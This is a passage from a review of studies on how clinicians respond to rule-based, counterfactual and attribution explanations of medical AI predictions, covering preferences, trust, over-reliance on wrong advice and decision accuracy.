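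The team then designed mock-up screens for a second study. On one screen, the clinician picks an alternative diagnosis and sees rules explaining why the program suggested ADHD instead. The patient's value appears in brackets beside each threshold, showing how far it exceeds the threshold. This puts a rule and part of a counterfactual in one line. For the ward patient, the line might read "lactate at least 4 (4.5)". It would show how far the lactate is from the threshold, but not that another value must also change before the output does.

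### Nurses, physicians and specialties

In the study by Brown and colleagues, physicians considered explanations more important after using them, and their average rating rose from 1.50 to 1.89 out of 2. The nurses' average stayed at 1.0. The team suspects that explanations are more useful for diagnosis and treatment planning than for nursing work that follows set protocols.

A German study found a similar difference. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) designed screens for a program that would recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. They showed four physicians and, separately, four nurses mock-ups with made-up data and no working model. The main screen showed how certain the program was and warned of unusual input values. Another screen gave more detail, including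 an attribution.

The nurses and physicians both correctly answered questions about the attribution, such as which measurement had an importance of 80%. Most nurses agreed that the attribution was easy to understand, but they tended to disagree that it suited everyday work. The physicians thought it suitable, although one asked what consequences to draw from it. A study that measured only understanding would not have shown the nurses' doubts about using the explanation.

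Before the screens existed, future users chose five explanations from a list of 17 that included counterfactuals, but they did not choose counterfactuals. When the team later asked whether anything should be added, both groups said no. The nurses had only heard the alternatives described, so their answer is weak evidence about counterfactuals.

Preferences also varied among doctors. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be hospitalised. Each doctor saw ten real cases, each with three explanations: SHAP scores, a small decision tree that approximated the opaque model's predictions for similar patients, and a Bayesian network, which is a separate prediction model that links variables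 by probabilities. The doctors rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them make a proper decision.

Clinicians rated SHAP highest on both questions and the Bayesian network lowest. The infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, who spoke aloud while working, liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads. That doctor and an infectious-disease specialist each spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP scores and more than 30 seconds on the tree. A display that combined the two would probably take even longer to read.

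Two clinicians judged each case independently, and their ratings agreed poorly for all three explanations. Individual taste seems to matter a great deal, and a different ten people could easily have given different averages. The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the team had selected half of the cases because the model was wrong.

Clinicians sometimes prefer counterfactuals to attributions for medical images. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found clear preferences in 14 of 18 studies that asked clinicians to compare methods. In the largest user study, clinicians preferred counterfactuals to two attribution methods, LIME and LRP, by a wide margin. This may be because a doctor can take in an altered scan at a glance but has to read a table of altered laboratory values line by line.

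### "Believable" rules and "false security"

*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. They generally preferred attributions because these were quick to read, but some found them too simple to be credible for a complex decision. Counterfactuals took longer to understand. Concerns included that counterfactuals draw attention away from the real patient to an imaginary one, and that nothing explains why the program chose that particular counterfactual.

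Rules reminded the interviewees of how doctors make decisions. Knowing how the model reached its prediction made it more "believable", as one interviewee put it, and gave a sense of control. Two of the ten who discussed this warned that a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

All four physicians in the study by Jung and colleagues considered the rule display unsuitable for clinical work, and one wrote "False security." Three agreed that it was easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer. The physicians objected so strongly that the team did not show the rules to the nurses.

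The obvious explanation is that the Dutch interviewees saw a rule model, whose rules were all of its reasoning, while the German physicians saw simplified rules that would only approximate the ventilator program. The physicians worried that such rules would make the program look simpler than it was and that a note saying so would take up screen space, neither of which is a problem when the rules are the model.

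But they also feared that inexperienced staff would learn rules that nobody had validated clinically. That could happen with a rule model too, since its rules may describe the model exactly and still be medically unsound. The risk is greater for ventilator settings, which staff could copy for other patients. The Dutch example used five unnamed measurements, X1 to X5, with arbitrary values, so nobody could have learned a harmful rule from it.

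If the relation to the model decided the matter, clinicians in other studies should also have rejected approximate rules. They mostly did not:

| Study | How the rules relate to the model | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues | The rules are the model | Believable, but too complicated if there are many |
| Jung and colleagues | They would approximate a planned program | Understandable, but unsuitable for clinical work |
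| Bergomi and colleagues | They approximate it, agreeing in 48 of 50 cases | Rated between SHAP and the Bayesian network |
| Brown and colleagues | They approximate it | Mildly positive ratings, mostly critical comments |
| Yesmin and colleagues | They produce one of its inputs | Preferred in combination with SHAP |

Clinicians rated the Bayesian network in Pavia below a tree that only imitated another model, even though the network was interpretable by design and they were looking at the model itself. The network did not consist of rules, so this is not direct evidence about rules, but it shows that a faithful display can be unpopular.

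The Dutch and German studies also differed in ways unrelated to fidelity. Röber and colleagues interviewed people one at a time and asked for their general thoughts. The four German physicians discussed the rules as a group, where one firm opinion can sway the rest, and then rated the rules' suitability for daily work. All four were anaesthesiology residents who had already worked on the ventilator project, so they probably knew more than most clinicians about how such approximations fail.

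The difference between exact and approximate rules therefore probably explains part of the German physicians' reaction, but not the overall pattern. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would show the same rules to two randomly chosen groups and tell one that the rules are the model and the other that they only approximate it.

### A rule and a counterfactual that do not match

The Dutch interviews also included a rule model and a counterfactual for the same imaginary patient, which makes them look like a test of the pair. The patient has X1 = 4, X2 = 9, X3 = 2, X4 = 2 and X5 = 7. Each rule that applies adds its weight to one outcome, and the outcome with the larger total is the prediction:

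1. X1 below 8 and X2 above 2: survives, weight 1.0.
2. X1 above 3 and X3 below 3: survives, weight 0.3.
3. X3 above 1 and X5 above 6: dies, weight 0.7.
4. X1 below 3 and X5 above 3: survives, weight 0.3.

Rules 1, 2 and 3 apply, so the prediction is survival, by 1.3 to 0.7. The counterfactual changes X1 to 2 and X3 to 5, and the material lists the new prediction as death. But with those values rules 1, 3 and 4 apply, which again gives survival, by 1.3 to 0.7.

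The duality theorem shows the conflict more quickly. Rule 1 outweighs the only rule that predicts death, so it is enough by itself to predict survival, and every counterfactual must break it. The printed counterfactual lowers X1 and does not break Rule 1. A correct one for these rules would raise X1 from 4 to 8, which leaves 0.7 for death against 0.3 for survival.

Röber and colleagues presented the rules as an alternative to an opaque model and the counterfactual as an explanation of such a model, so this is not exactly an error. But it means the interviewees never saw a rule and a counterfactual for the same decision by the same model. They gave opinions on each type separately, as in the study by Brown and colleagues.

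About half of the interviewees also asked, without prompting, which data the developers had used, how many patients it included and how the team had validated the model. Neither type of explanation provides this information. Other interviewees wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues first planned to show certainty as a percentage, but found that users could mistake 50% for a random guess even when no other diagnosis was more likely, so they replaced the number with a five-point scale in words.

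### Technical scores and people's ratings

Developers usually compare counterfactual methods using computed scores, such as how many values changed and by how much. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such scores match people's opinions of the explanations. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Then 167 members of the public each rated 12 of them by answering five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The team averaged the answers into one quality rating.

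Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one score correlated significantly with this rating, and the correlation was weak (0.31). That score compares how close the altered case is to real cases with the new output and to real cases with other outputs. The number of changes, their total size and the other four scores all had correlations below 0.1.

The results also depended on the topic. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no" in the questionnaire, and they do not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. For heart disease, no score correlated significantly with any rating.

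The team tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the scores, using five types of prediction model, but most of the predictions were worse than guessing the average rating every time. For satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, the best combination explained about a third of the variation in ratings, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

These results weaken, but do not refute, the common argument that a method suits clinicians because it changes few values, which the breast-cancer study in the previous section assumed. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study behind these results could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Its participants were also not clinicians, and a cardiologist might reject a counterfactual with an unrealistic combination of test results that most members of the public would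 accept.

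## Effects on trust, reliance and the quality of decisions

An explanation can increase the number of correct decisions and also the number of mistakes that clinicians copy from an AI program. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, such as whether each one needs intensive care, and is right about 80 of them. One group of clinicians sees only the program's answers, and a similar group also sees explanations. With invented numbers, the results might be:

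| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 76 |

Reliance is how often clinicians act on the program's answer, which they do for 68 patients without explanations and 88 with them. Reliance is appropriate when clinicians follow right answers and reject wrong ones. With explanations, they follow more of the right answers (90%, up from 75%) but reject fewer of the wrong ones (20%, down from 60%). Correct decisions still rise because the program is right more often than it is wrong. The table does not include trust because it is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire.

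When there are several possible diagnoses, appropriate reliance on AI does not guarantee a correct decision, because a clinician can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong diagnosis. This cannot happen in a yes-or-no task, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

Whether the explanations helped depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. They prevent 12 rejections of right answers but cause 8 more acceptances of wrong ones, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. It also depends on the program's accuracy. If the clinicians' rates of accepting right and wrong answers stayed the same but the program was right about only 70 patients in 100, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from about 70.5 to 69. They would increase it only if the program was right about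 more than 73 patients in 100.

Both groups also do worse than the program alone, which would get 80 right. Clinicians can beat it only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones. Here, the group without explanations rejects 12 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and the group with explanations rejects 4 wrong answers and 8 right ones.

### When all the advice is right

Panigutti and colleagues tested the Doctor XAI screen, which shows a rule and the absent diagnoses that would have changed the prediction. They recruited health workers online and analysed the answers of 41, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each participant estimated a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future, saw the program's prediction and then gave a second estimate. They did this for two similar patients, with an explanation for only one of them.

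The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |program's answer − first estimate|

The weight is the fraction of the distance from a person's starting estimate to the program's answer that the person moved, with the program's answer counted as 100% in every case. The median weight was 0.33 with an explanation and 0.12 without one, a statistically significant difference. At those weights, someone who started at 40% would move to about 60% with an explanation and about 47% without one.

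In the questionnaires, however, participants did not report significantly more trust in the version with explanations, more confidence in their second estimate or a stronger intention to use the program. Panigutti and colleagues treat the larger change in participants' estimates as "implicit" trust and conclude that explanations increase trust. If trust means an attitude, their experiment shows that reliance increased without a significant increase in trust.

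The experiment also did not test how people respond to the program's mistakes, because the team used only patients whose heart attacks the program had correctly predicted. In terms of the 100 patients, it covers only the 80 right answers. Moving closer to the program's prediction was therefore always an improvement, but the same explanation might have moved people just as far towards a false alarm. Some participants also complained that the explanation contained too much information and slowed them down. The team's redesigned screen shows a sentence first and more detail on request, but only ten members of the team have evaluated it.

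*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) also measured how far clinicians accepted advice. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about invented patients before and after seeing a program's advice. All of them had experience prescribing blood products before operations. They accepted more of the advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or with SHAP scores. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings correlated with acceptance.

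This is good evidence that clinicians respond better to clinical language than to a chart of scores. But acceptance would also rise if they followed more wrong advice. The clinicians given the clinical explanation also saw the SHAP scores, so they had more information as well as clearer wording.

### When some of the advice is wrong

The most direct test of rule explanations comes from diabetes self-management, where people choose their own insulin doses. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, gave lay participants advice with a rule, with an example of a similar situation, or with no explanation. Rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system. Both rules and examples made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. The researchers suggest both types of explanation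 describe a single decision without giving the underlying reasons. Someone who reads "a lower dose because you plan to exercise for more than 30 minutes" learns what the system responded to, but needs to know some physiology to judge whether the response makes sense.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants to choose treatments for invented patients. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of experts. Recommendations from a program did not significantly improve the clinicians' accuracy. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, accuracy fell significantly below what the clinicians achieved alone. Easily understood explanations may therefore make bad advice more dangerous.

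Counterfactuals did somewhat better in a small study of stroke rehabilitation. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, asked seven therapists and ten lay people to judge how well stroke survivors moved during exercises. Both groups relied too much on wrong AI outputs, but counterfactuals reduced this over-reliance by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted the most important features, plausibly because a therapist can compare the altered movement with the real one and notice if the difference is trivial. The size of the effect is very uncertain with only 17 participants, and the feature explanations may themselves have encouraged over-reliance.

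A larger study of cancer treatment was less encouraging. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues with 41 physicians and pharmacists who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions. It compared counterfactuals, similar cases and two other types of explanation with no explanation. Participants found counterfactuals and similar cases the easiest to understand. As in the table of 100 patients, explanations led to more recommendations being accepted but did not help identify the wrong ones.

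In the COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues, doctors agreed with the model 86% of the time, which suggests how strong the effect can be. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so the doctors must have accepted at least 72% of its wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. All the doctors saw explanations, so it is unclear how many wrong predictions they would have accepted without them.

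Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They randomly assigned 457 American hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations, and asked them to diagnose invented patients with acute breathing failure. Some predictions came from a model with a deliberate bias, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, and for the biased model these parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without any AI, and their accuracy changed as follows:

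| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A rule might have exposed the bias better. "Pneumonia because the patient is at least 80" is plainly a bad reason, whereas with a coloured patch on an X-ray, the reader has to guess what in that area influenced the model. But the experiment did not include rules, and van der Waa and colleagues found that people also followed wrong advice when it was explained with rules.

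Clinicians may also not read an explanation more carefully when the AI is wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while they considered an AI's recommendations. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. An explanation that would reveal a mistake to a careful reader does little good if clinicians read it no more closely than any other.

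### Counterfactuals given as ranges

If the other findings permit it, a counterfactual can give a range, such as "low risk if lactate were between 1 and 3.9", instead of a single altered value. It then resembles a rule, like the counterfactual rules that LORE produces.

The Dutch team that interviewed clinicians about rules and counterfactuals has since tested this idea on members of the public. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. The team randomly assigned them to receive no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, ordinary counterfactuals or ranges.

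The experiment had three parts. In the first, participants saw the AI's prediction and its explanation, then estimated the true price. In the second, they estimated the price and guessed what the AI would predict. In the third, they decided whether to make the estimate themselves or let the AI make it.

In the first part, the group with ranges gave more accurate estimates than the group without explanations, and in the third it handed over more decisions to the AI. Ordinary counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect on either. None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the AI's output, so the ranges may have helped them use a prediction without teaching them how the model worked.

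The extra reliance appeared only when participants could see all ten features of a house. When they could see only seven, all the groups chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. On a hospital ward, some test results are nearly always missing or late, so the seven-feature condition may be the more realistic one.

Röber and colleagues' results are weaker than their claim that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. In the first part of the study, ranges differed significantly from no explanation, while ordinary counterfactuals narrowly missed significance. The difference between ranges and ordinary counterfactuals was not significant.

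Relying more on the AI probably helped here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgement. But the task did not test whether they could recognise a bad prediction. A participant who always chose the AI would have counted as highly reliant whether or not its estimate for a particular house was sensible.

### Trust, confidence and accuracy

Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and in two the result depended on the explanation. This count mildly favours explanations, but the studies vary greatly in quality, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias in every one as moderate or higher. One of the five studies that reported an increase did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians and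 found that those who thought the results were easier to understand were more willing to use AI. This association between two opinions does not show that adding an explanation would make physicians more willing.

A higher average trust rating would not necessarily be an improvement, because clinicians ought to trust a model less if it is wrong about many patients. An explanation that makes such a model's weaknesses obvious should lower their ratings.

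Confidence can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested the program AICare with 16 clinicians in China. It predicts death within a year for patients with kidney failure and premature birth for pregnant women. The screen shows how the risk has changed over time, which factors contributed most, and a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records.

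Clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, a statistically significant increase, and they found the work less demanding. The team could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, all in one kidney department. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% (25 of 40 decisions) to 72.5% (29 of 40), but a difference of four decisions could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right about eight of the ten patients, so on average the clinicians did worse with its help than they would have by always following it.

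The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73.3% to 60%. Neither change was significant. In screen recordings from a slightly larger group, senior clinicians inspected the risk curve and compared it with the patient's current results more often than junior ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the senior clinicians were testing the AI's reasoning, while the juniors used it to organise their own. This is plausible, but the recordings included only three juniors.

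The ordinary display had no AI, so even a large improvement would not have shown that the explanations were responsible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, by Jin and colleagues, reports the effects of predictions and explanations separately. The 35 neurosurgeons in the study graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the gain from adding an explanation was not significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the explanation, 31% were incorrect.

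Trust appears to affect reliance, although questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked 20 doctors to diagnose 30 invented patients each, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The researchers then looked at the next case where the doctor initially disagreed with the AI. Doctors with high trust switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected a right diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

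Further groups of doctors saw written explanations. Their accuracy fell when the AI always gave reasons for its diagnosis, but giving reasons only to doctors with low trust raised those doctors' accuracy. Reasons why the AI might be wrong, such as another disease that fitted the symptoms, helped doctors with high trust. The same explanation can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the reader trusts the AI too little or too much.

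The program may be hard to use on a ward because it needed a new trust rating after every case, and the researchers could not reliably predict trust from the doctors' behaviour alone. In practice, clinicians also rarely learn the right answer before they see the next patient.

A counterfactual explanation describes only the model, so it does not give a reason why the AI might be wrong. Designers who hope counterfactuals will make people more critical may need to add a question such as "Could this lactate value be wrong?"

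Slowing people down may also help. In the same series of experiments, lay people answering science questions relied less on wrong advice when a high trust rating triggered a ten-second pause before they could respond. They received no additional information during the pause.

### The lay people behind the case for counterfactuals

The imaging review rates counterfactuals and other explanations based on examples as more promising than attributions. It covers 51 studies and separates their effects on clinicians' opinions from their effects on safety, meaning whether clinicians avoid accepting the AI's mistakes:

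| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Two of the six studies of safety found that explanations reduced it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The review rated the risk of bias as high in about 60% of all included studies, mainly because few clinicians took part.

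The review's strongest evidence for counterfactuals is an experiment with 118 people, whom it counts among its 861 clinicians. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) recruited them on a website for paid online tasks, and only eight reported any experience in health care. The review mentions elsewhere that they were not experts, but still uses the experiment to support its conclusions about clinicians. The strong preference for altered scans described in the previous section also came from these lay participants.

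Mertes and colleagues trained a neural network to turn an X-ray of healthy lungs into one that an AI would classify as pneumonia, and the reverse. Participants saw either these altered images or one of two kinds of attribution, LIME and LRP, which highlight parts of the original. They had to predict how the AI would classify each of 12 X-rays. Those who saw altered images were much better at this, and more of them realised that the AI based its classifications on cloudy areas in the lungs. They were also more satisfied with the explanations.

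This experiment is strong evidence that counterfactual images can help lay people understand an image classifier. Pneumonia changes the texture of the lungs, which an altered image shows directly and a highlighted region does not. The advantage might be much smaller for radiologists, who already know what pneumonia looks like. The experiment also had no group without explanations, and it did not measure whether anyone made better diagnoses.

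Mertes and colleagues found that participants trusted the AI significantly more with counterfactuals than with LRP, but not significantly more than with LIME, although the review states that counterfactuals beat both attribution methods on every measure, including trust. They chose the 12 images so that the AI was wrong about six of them. Participants learned what the AI had decided but not whether it was right, so higher trust meant more trust in an AI that was wrong half the time.

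Some studies of clinicians support explanations that make people consider alternatives. The review describes an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Compared with seeing a single prediction, this improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer to the AI's reliability. In another experiment by the same group, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs encourage comparison, as a counterfactual does, but neither gives the smallest change that would alter a model's output, so the results are indirect evidence for counterfactual explanations.

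### Validation or explanation

Some critics think hospitals should worry less about explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods cannot reassure a clinician that a particular decision is right. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not whether the model used a medically sensible feature there. The clinician has to infer that, and people tend to assume the model used the feature they would have used. The explanation is also an approximation that can itself be wrong, so the clinician has two outputs to check instead of one.

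Critics of explanation methods compare AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work and are reasonably safe. By the same reasoning, the critics argue, a hospital should ask for thorough testing of a model on different groups of patients, and explanations cannot replace this testing. They accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model.

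This criticism applies only partly to exact rules and counterfactuals. A developer can prove that they describe the model correctly, but the model's output can still be wrong. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also supports the critics. Testing the biased model on older patients without pneumonia would have revealed its fault before any clinician used it, whereas the explanations did not protect the clinicians who saw its predictions.

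Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concludes that developers should use interpretable models instead. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites this argument and reports that interpretability need not reduce accuracy in detecting thickened heart muscle. Yet it explains its model's predictions with SHAP, a post hoc method of the kind Rudin warns against. Interpretable models also need testing, because an easily understood rule can still be wrong.

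Another reply is that testing gives only an average. A hospital may know that a program is right about 80 patients in 100, but a clinician has to decide about one of them. Earlier tests of the program would not reveal that this patient's blood sample was spoiled, while a rule that included lactate would at least show the clinician which result to check. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence that clinicians use explanations to catch such errors.

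Some of the best evidence comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings. An AI helped them either from the start or only after they had finished their own scoring. The AI was either opaque or transparent, and the transparent version showed its confidence, the threshold it used and which signals had mattered. When the professionals used the AI to check their finished scoring, their performance at identifying individual events was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one.

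The transparent version took longer to use, and most participants preferred to have help from the start because it was faster. The transparent version also differed from the opaque one in several ways, so knowing the AI's confidence might have helped more than the explanation did. Some comparisons scored participants against the same clinical standard that the developers had used to train the AI, and people who agree more with the AI will usually score better against that standard. Even so, Kraft and colleagues tested professionals on a realistic task, and their result is a counterexample to the claim that explanations never improve performance.

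The order of work may have mattered as much as the explanation, because someone who has already marked the recording has an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. In the ward example, a nurse could write down whether the patient looks worse and only then see the alarm and its explanation.

A thoroughly tested model may still not help anyone. The imaging review describes an emergency department where 45 physicians received a model's predictions along with highlighted X-rays during routine care for suspected COVID-19. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Hospitals therefore also have to test how clinicians use a model, whether or not it comes with explanations.

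### A rule and a counterfactual in the same trial

The Doctor XAI experiment comes closest to testing the combination, but Panigutti and colleagues compared their screen only with the prediction alone. Participants may have moved closer to the prediction because of the rule, the absent diagnoses, or simply having more to read. Separating these effects would have required two more groups, one shown only the rule and one shown only the absent diagnoses. The experiment would also have needed some wrong predictions.

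The imaging review lists only one of its 51 studies under both counterfactuals and rules, an article on dementia by Singh and colleagues (2025). According to the review's classification, they asked clinicians about usefulness and preferences but addressed their decisions only indirectly. The review covers only medical images, so a trial of the combination with laboratory values or other tabular records may exist. None of the studies described here compared clinicians' decisions when they were given a rule, a counterfactual or both.

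Showing rules and counterfactuals together may not combine the benefits found for each separately. Rules slightly improved lay people's understanding in the diabetes study, and counterfactuals reduced over-reliance in the stroke study, but a screen with both takes longer to read, and clinicians may skip part of it. Clinicians might also take agreement between the two explanations as a sign that the prediction is right. Explanations that accurately describe the same model will always be consistent, even when its prediction is wrong.

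Suppose the less sick of the two invented patients, whose only abnormal finding is lactate, had a spoiled blood sample. The screen would show "high risk because lactate is at least 4" and "low risk if lactate were 3.9". One clinician might see two matching explanations and call for help, while another might notice that the alarm depends on a single blood test and repeat it. A trial would have to include patients like this one to find out which reaction is more common.
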